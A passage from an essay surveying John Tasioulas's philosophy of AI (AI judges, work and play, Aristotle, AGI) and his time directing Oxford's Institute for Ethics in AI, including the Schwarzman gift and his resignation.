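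Suppose, then, that a program sends a burglar to prison for three years. He is entitled to an explanation, and Tasioulas sees four ways in which it could fail:

1. There may be no explanation available, because the company keeps the program secret or even its makers don't understand it.
2. The explanation may be too technical for the burglar to follow.
3. It may be the wrong kind of explanation. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. A sentencing program might likewise rely on patterns that have nothing to do with the law.
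4. The program may offer good legal reasons that played no part in producing the sentence.

Language models can now write fluent legal reasons, so the second and third problems are less serious than they were in 2023. The fourth problem remains because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Tasioulas thinks even a perfect explanation would not be enough, because a judge should also be answerable, meaning that someone has committed themselves to the law and stands behind this particular decision. The people who designed and adopted the program are responsible for it in general, but none of them decided the burglar's case. He also values the reciprocity of a trial, in which the accused and the judge both try to work out what the law requires and each recognises the other as able to do so. He draws an analogy from Plato's *Laws*, where a doctor who treats slaves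 simply issues prescriptions, while one who treats free citizens explains the illness and seeks the patient's consent.

A preference utilitarian could accept much of this. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew a human might make more mistakes. If enough people feel that way, their preferences count against using the machine. If people came to prefer the algorithm, this utilitarian objection would disappear, but Tasioulas would say that they had still lost something.

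He would decide case by case whether courts should use AI judges, because better or faster decisions might outweigh the loss in some areas of law. Critics may also object that he compares real machines with ideal judges, since human judges can be opaque and sometimes invent their reasons afterwards. He answers that human judges at least have the potential to do better, but this is little comfort to someone whose judge never does.

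Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, raised another difficulty when Tasioulas presented the chapter in September 2025 at the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025). Stern (2025), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, pointed out that people accept juries even though juries give no reasons. She suggested that the real problem with AI judges might be the absence of a human and moral framework. This fits Tasioulas's ideas about reciprocity, which he sees juries as extending to ordinary citizens. But her objection suggests that he asks for too much when he makes explanation central.

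Stern also warned that tools meant only to support judges can end up shaping their decisions. A Chinese system called Phoenix reportedly drafts judgments for judges to review and sign, and courts have used it in more than 15,000 cases. The chapter deals mainly with machines that replace judges, so it is less useful for this problem. In a lecture published by the UK Judiciary (2026), the speaker drew a similar distinction between helping judges and replacing them, urging lawyers and judges to embrace AI but opposing machine-made judgments without the parties' consent.

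### Work and play

Tasioulas's concern with participation leads him to ask what people would lose if machines did most of the work. In "Work and Play in the Shadow of AI" (2024; excerpted in Big Think as *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*), he argues that a universal basic income would replace wages but not the friendship, recognition and chance to contribute to society that work also offers. He thinks the central good of work is achievement, which he defines as using our powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end.

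Governments could protect jobs by restricting AI, but Tasioulas fears workers would feel their efforts were pointless, because they would know a machine could do the job more efficiently. He compares them to people in unnecessary state-created jobs in the Soviet Union. So he asks where achievement could come from if most people no longer found it in work.

His earlier work suggests play as one answer. In *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers, he and the philosopher Thomas Hurka disagreed about why games are worth playing. Hurka started from Bernard Suits's definition of a game, in which players accept rules that make a goal harder to reach. Golfers could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but they agree to use clubs. Hurka argued that this difficulty makes success an achievement, which gives playing its value.

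Tasioulas reversed the order, putting play before achievement. *Games and the Good Life* (Ridge 2021) reports his point that people enjoy bingo and blind man's buff without achieving much. He also imagined Joe, who spends twelve hours a day counting blades of grass by hand and fasts every other day. Joe overcomes great difficulty, but Tasioulas thinks he achieves nothing of value, because difficulty counts as achievement only if the activity is already worthwhile for some other reason. In games, that reason is usually play. Ridge thinks both men are partly right, since in some games the achievement adds to the value of the play.

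This argument applies to AI because a person who insists on doing a job the hard way when a machine can do it better may look uncomfortably like Joe. Games are different because their value doesn't depend on producing a result efficiently. People still play chess, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, is more optimistic, and argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) that a life of play could be a good replacement for work. *All Play and No Work?* is more sceptical, and focuses on research and art, which people value for their own sake and which AI might also take over. Tasioulas's 2006 theory gives the sceptics some support. Curing a disease is an achievement partly because the cure matters, and no game has a result that matters in that way.

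### Aristotle and democracy

*AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) grounds these views in Aristotle's philosophy. Tasioulas wrote the paper with Josiah Ober, a Stanford scholar of ancient Greek politics, for the Lyceum Project, an initiative on Aristotle and AI. They reject the idea that a new technology requires a new ethics, and argue that Aristotle offers the most compelling framework for dealing with AI.

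Aristotle held that human beings are rational and social by nature, and live well by exercising these capacities together in a political community. On this view, AI is good for people when it helps them to reason, cooperate and govern themselves, and bad when it leaves those abilities unused. This gives people a reason to value participation regardless of what they want.

But Aristotle is difficult to rely on for some of these subjects. He defended slavery, excluded women from politics and looked down on manual labour. In the *Politics* he remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, so he might have welcomed automation. Tasioulas acknowledges in the 2024 essay that his respect for ordinary work is a modern idea. A critic could also accept that people should use their reason without accepting that human nature determines what is good for them.

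### The distant future

Tasioulas has long regarded speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of abilities, as a distraction from present harms. In 2019 he thought AGI lay "at best in the very remote future", and in 2022 he still seriously doubted that it would arrive in the foreseeable future. These forecasts have held up poorly. A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and draft legal opinions, so his distinction between narrow and general AI no longer separates present problems from remote ones.

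However, his concern about present harms does not depend on the forecast. In the University of Oxford's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI*, he worries most about human dignity and democracy, but also about AI in weapons and warfare. *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, argues that talk of AGI can itself weaken democracy by encouraging people to overlook the differences between human beings and machines.

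Tasioulas has also questioned the usual argument that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity while pursuing some trivial goal, such as making paper clips. He asks why a truly superhuman intelligence would not also be able to reason about morality and act on it. This is weak reassurance, because a machine might understand morality and still not act on it. A machine that was merely very good at achieving its goals would be dangerous whether or not it counted as intelligent.

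He is more persuasive about what could go wrong under AI rulers that were just, benevolent and far wiser than any human. People might be unable to understand the principles behind the rulers' decisions, and would lose the freedom to govern themselves. He suggests that such rulers might see this and leave humanity to run its own affairs, stepping in only to prevent the most devastating mistakes.

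## What did he do as director of the Institute, and what followed?

### The Schwarzman gift

The Institute was planned and funded before Tasioulas joined it. In June 2019 Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million. It was the University's largest gift since the Renaissance, according to Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019).

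The gift was mainly for a building, the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, which would house seven subjects, from English to theology, together for the first time, with a shared library and a 500-seat concert hall. The Institute would have its offices there and belong to the Faculty of Philosophy. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* does not specify how much of the money was for the building and how much for the Institute, but the building presumably took most of it. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist and the head of Jesus College, had led the proposal for the Institute.

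That September, a group called Oxford Against Schwarzman published an open letter opposing the gift. *Billionaire's Oxford donation sparks protest*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reported 42 signatories, and the number later passed 100. The letter called the money "the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". The campaigners accused Blackstone of aggressive evictions and of contributing to deforestation in the Amazon through a Brazilian company, Hidrovias. They also objected to Schwarzman's support for Donald Trump. They wanted the University to publish its checks on him and to let an elected body of staff, students, alumni and local people review future donations.

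Blackstone called the accusations false. It said Hidrovias had no stake in the road that critics blamed for the deforestation, and that Blackstone had created more than 64,000 rental homes since 2012. A University spokesperson told Cherwell that Schwarzman had passed a review of ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues, and that donors may not influence academic work. Cherwell's *'Oxford Against Schwarzman' anticipates billionaire's arrival with new call to action* quotes the Vice-Chancellor, Louise Richardson, who had asked the Guardian whether people really thought Oxford should refuse "the biggest gift in modern times".

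The University's rule on academic freedom is a reasonable answer to the worry that a donor might steer research, but not to the complaint about secrecy, because outsiders can't judge a review they haven't seen. Tasioulas was still at King's when Oxford accepted the money.

### His plan for the Institute

In September 2020 the University announced the Institute's first team of seven, which TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, describes in *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*. The team consisted of Tasioulas; two associate professors of philosophy, Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown, each with a college fellowship; two postdoctoral fellows, Carina Prunkl and Ted Lechterman; and two doctoral students. The University presented Véliz's book *Privacy Is Power*, published the same month, as one of the Institute's first pieces of work, though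 she must have written it before she joined.

Tasioulas explained his aims to Pickles that autumn and to Charlie Taben in 2022, in *Interview with John Tasioulas* on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

He wanted the Institute's academics to hold established posts rather than depend on "soft money", meaning short-term grants, so that they could work on whatever questions interested them and other Oxford philosophers would treat them as colleagues. The alternative, he said, was "parallel play", the nursery-school term for children playing side by side but not together. By the time he spoke to Taben, the Institute had filled three of its five planned posts for professors and associate professors. It also had four postdoctoral fellows. Such fellowships are normally temporary, so the policy did little for the most junior staff.

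Philosophy was to be the Institute's central discipline. Tasioulas told Pickles that he knew of no other centre for AI ethics so firmly embedded in philosophy, and that Oxford had the largest philosophy department in the English-speaking world. But he thinks English-speaking philosophy is prone to scientism, the habit of treating science as the model for all knowledge, and he hoped that classics, history and literature would correct this. He wanted computer scientists involved to stop the philosophers from speculating about things AI could not feasibly do. This was sensible, although what AI could feasibly do changed a great deal over the next three years.

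Tasioulas did not think anyone could be an expert on the ethics of AI as a whole, because AI affects medicine, law, the arts, warfare and much else. He thought a researcher would need both training in a discipline such as philosophy and real knowledge of one of these areas.

Tasioulas saw bioethics, which deals with moral questions in medicine and biology, as both a model and a warning for AI ethics. Its leading figures, such as Onora O'Neill, Jonathan Glover and Mary Warnock, worked on it as part of a much broader interest in philosophy. Following his Oxford colleague Julian Savulescu, Tasioulas argued that medical ethics becomes thin and bureaucratic when it loses this connection. He thought a lot of AI ethics already had the same problem, and said too much of it was "a rehash of the language of corporate governance".

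He also regretted that no philosopher had been involved in a recent House of Lords report on AI, although philosophers had once played an active part in government reports on IVF, censorship and gambling. Committees produced those reports too, so he seems to want committee members who know some philosophy, rather than to object to committees as such.

Tasioulas wanted the general public to feel free to come to the Institute's events and argue. He also hoped that undergraduates in any subject would encounter the ethics of AI during their degrees. But he did not want philosophers to make the decisions, since they have "no political authority to do that". His example was the Covid-19 pandemic, when politicians often promised to follow the science. Scientists can predict what a policy will do, but someone still has to decide how much prosperity to give up for better health. He thinks philosophers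 can clarify such choices, but that citizens and their representatives should make them.

When Taben asked what success would look like, Tasioulas said he hoped to make "some contribution" to a democratic culture in which informed citizens deliberate as equals. This aim is modest, but it would be very hard to tell whether any institute had achieved it.

### What the Institute did under him

The third of the five posts went to Ekaterina Hertog, a sociologist who studies how AI affects work, including housework. The fourth was for a moral philosopher at St Edmund Hall, an Oxford college, who would in effect succeed Susan Hurley, one of Tasioulas's teachers. Linda Eggert was about to take up a post at the college when Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy published *Oxford Philosophy 2024* (2024). She had just won an American prize for work on the philosophy of war and peace. Tasioulas had expected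 the fifth post to be in political science or law. It is probably the one held by Ignacio Cofone, Professor of Law and Regulation of AI, who was at Oxford by November 2024.

Only one of the four colleagues named in the 2020 announcement, Véliz, is still on the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2026 staff list, *Institute team*. Postdoctoral fellows usually move on after a few years, but Phillips-Brown held one of the associate professorships.

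In October 2021 the Institute set up an eight-member Advisory Council, which was to meet twice a year. The University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI launches Advisory Council and website* lists the members, who included the film-maker and children's rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and O'Neill, with whom Tasioulas had disagreed about human rights. Two members worked for large companies, Fernanda Viégas at Google and Anand Rao at the accountancy and consulting firm PwC. Véliz had promised research "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech", so appointing a Google scientist was slightly awkward, even though the Council could only advise.

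The Institute also joined philosophers at the Australian National University, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Toronto in a network called Philosophy, AI and Society (PAIS), led by Seth Lazar in Canberra. Tasioulas joined because he thought good graduate students wouldn't choose a field unless they expected it to offer them jobs, and no single university could assure them of that. The network held its first doctoral colloquium in March 2023 at Corpus Christi, Tasioulas's old college, according to the Institute's *PAIS Doctoral Colloquium Overview* (2023).

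OxTalks, the University's events calendar, lists him as host or co-host of about forty public events between October 2022 and February 2025. Many were lunchtime seminars on subjects such as digital democracy in Taiwan, AI in schools and the care of older people. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, gave the annual lecture in 2023, and the political philosopher Joshua Cohen gave it in 2024. One seminar each year was for the winners of a student essay prize named after the philosopher Bernard Williams.

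Some of the guests held views that Tasioulas had criticised in print. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, gave a seminar in March 2024 on products that people buy but wish did not exist. In February 2025 Tasioulas hosted a colloquium with Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* had been Tasioulas's main example of preference utilitarianism in AI. The calendar doesn't list who attended these events, so it is hard to tell how far they reached beyond the University.

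The largest event was the Lyceum Project conference, held on 20 June 2024 at the Athens Conservatory, next to the site of Aristotle's school. More than 440 people attended. The Institute organised the conference with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the Greek research centre Demokritos and the World Human Forum. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, spoke in support of holding a global conference on AI ethics in Athens every year.

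In March 2025 the Institute launched the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, a five-year scheme to influence regulation, industry practice and public awareness. Caroline Green, the Institute's director of research, leads it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025) names the first four fellows:

- Alondra Nelson, working on how to put ethical frameworks for AI into practice
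- Cass Sunstein, working on AI prediction and people's aversion to it
- Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, working on bias in AI systems
- Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, working on digital human rights

The programme differs from what Tasioulas first described. It runs for a fixed term on money from Schwarzman's foundation, and its first fellows were already well known and had positions elsewhere. It may well have more effect on policy than a few extra lectureships would, but it makes the Institute more dependent on one donor.

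Green also led a project on generative AI in social care. Its summit in Oxford that month brought together 150 people, including care workers and people who had received care, and the care minister spoke. A white paper written with participants followed. This was probably the closest the Institute came under Tasioulas to the public deliberation he had in mind, though it was about one fairly specific use of AI.

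### Public and advisory roles

In 2022 Schmidt Sciences, a research funder set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made Tasioulas a Senior Fellow of its AI2050 programme. Existing human rights frameworks are older than AI, so his project was to propose new rights. He also planned to write guidelines to help developers build these rights into their systems, and to study how AI could improve public deliberation. One result was a 2023 Sunday Times article, written with Shadbolt, on six ways to contain AI.

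Proposing new rights is consistent with Tasioulas's theory, which allows new technology to create them, even though he complains that human rights law has grown too much. Each proposal would still have to pass his own test of whether the interest behind it justifies a duty.

He also advised several public bodies:

- the Greek prime minister's High-Level Advisory Committee on AI
- the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, which studies new technologies for the parliament, where he sat on the international advisory board
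- the AI Consultative Group of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work

His biographies give no dates for these three roles. The Petrie-Flom Center's biography describes the Greek and European roles in the past tense and leaves out the American one, which appears in a University of Oxford profile written while he was still director. It is unclear what advice he gave or whether anyone acted on it.

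### Resignation and after

Tasioulas resigned as director in September 2025. That November, Bloomberg reported that he had resigned during a five-month internal University investigation into harassment allegations against him. He denies the allegations and said he would take legal action, according to an update in Leiter Reports' *Sexual harassment at Oxford (a continuing saga, alas)*. No outcome of the investigation or of any legal action appears to be public.

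His successor is Edward Harcourt, a professor of philosophy at Oxford and a fellow of Keble College, who works on ethics and the philosophy of mind. The University first appointed him as interim director for 12 months, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. On its more recent pages, the Institute calls him simply the director and doesn't say whether the post is now permanent.

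Before taking the job, Harcourt was director of research, strategy and innovation at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body, from 2018 to 2022. There he helped to develop a national programme on responsible AI. He wants the Institute to build closer relationships with government and private companies as well as within Oxford. The Institute has now moved into the Schwarzman Centre, and Schwarzman's gifts have grown to £185 million.

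Tasioulas now lives in Sydney. The Petrie-Flom Center's biography mentions no current university post, but he is still a Senior Fellow of AI2050. He is working on a project about humanistic AI ethics with Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist best known for arguing that ordinary citizens should have a more direct part in government.
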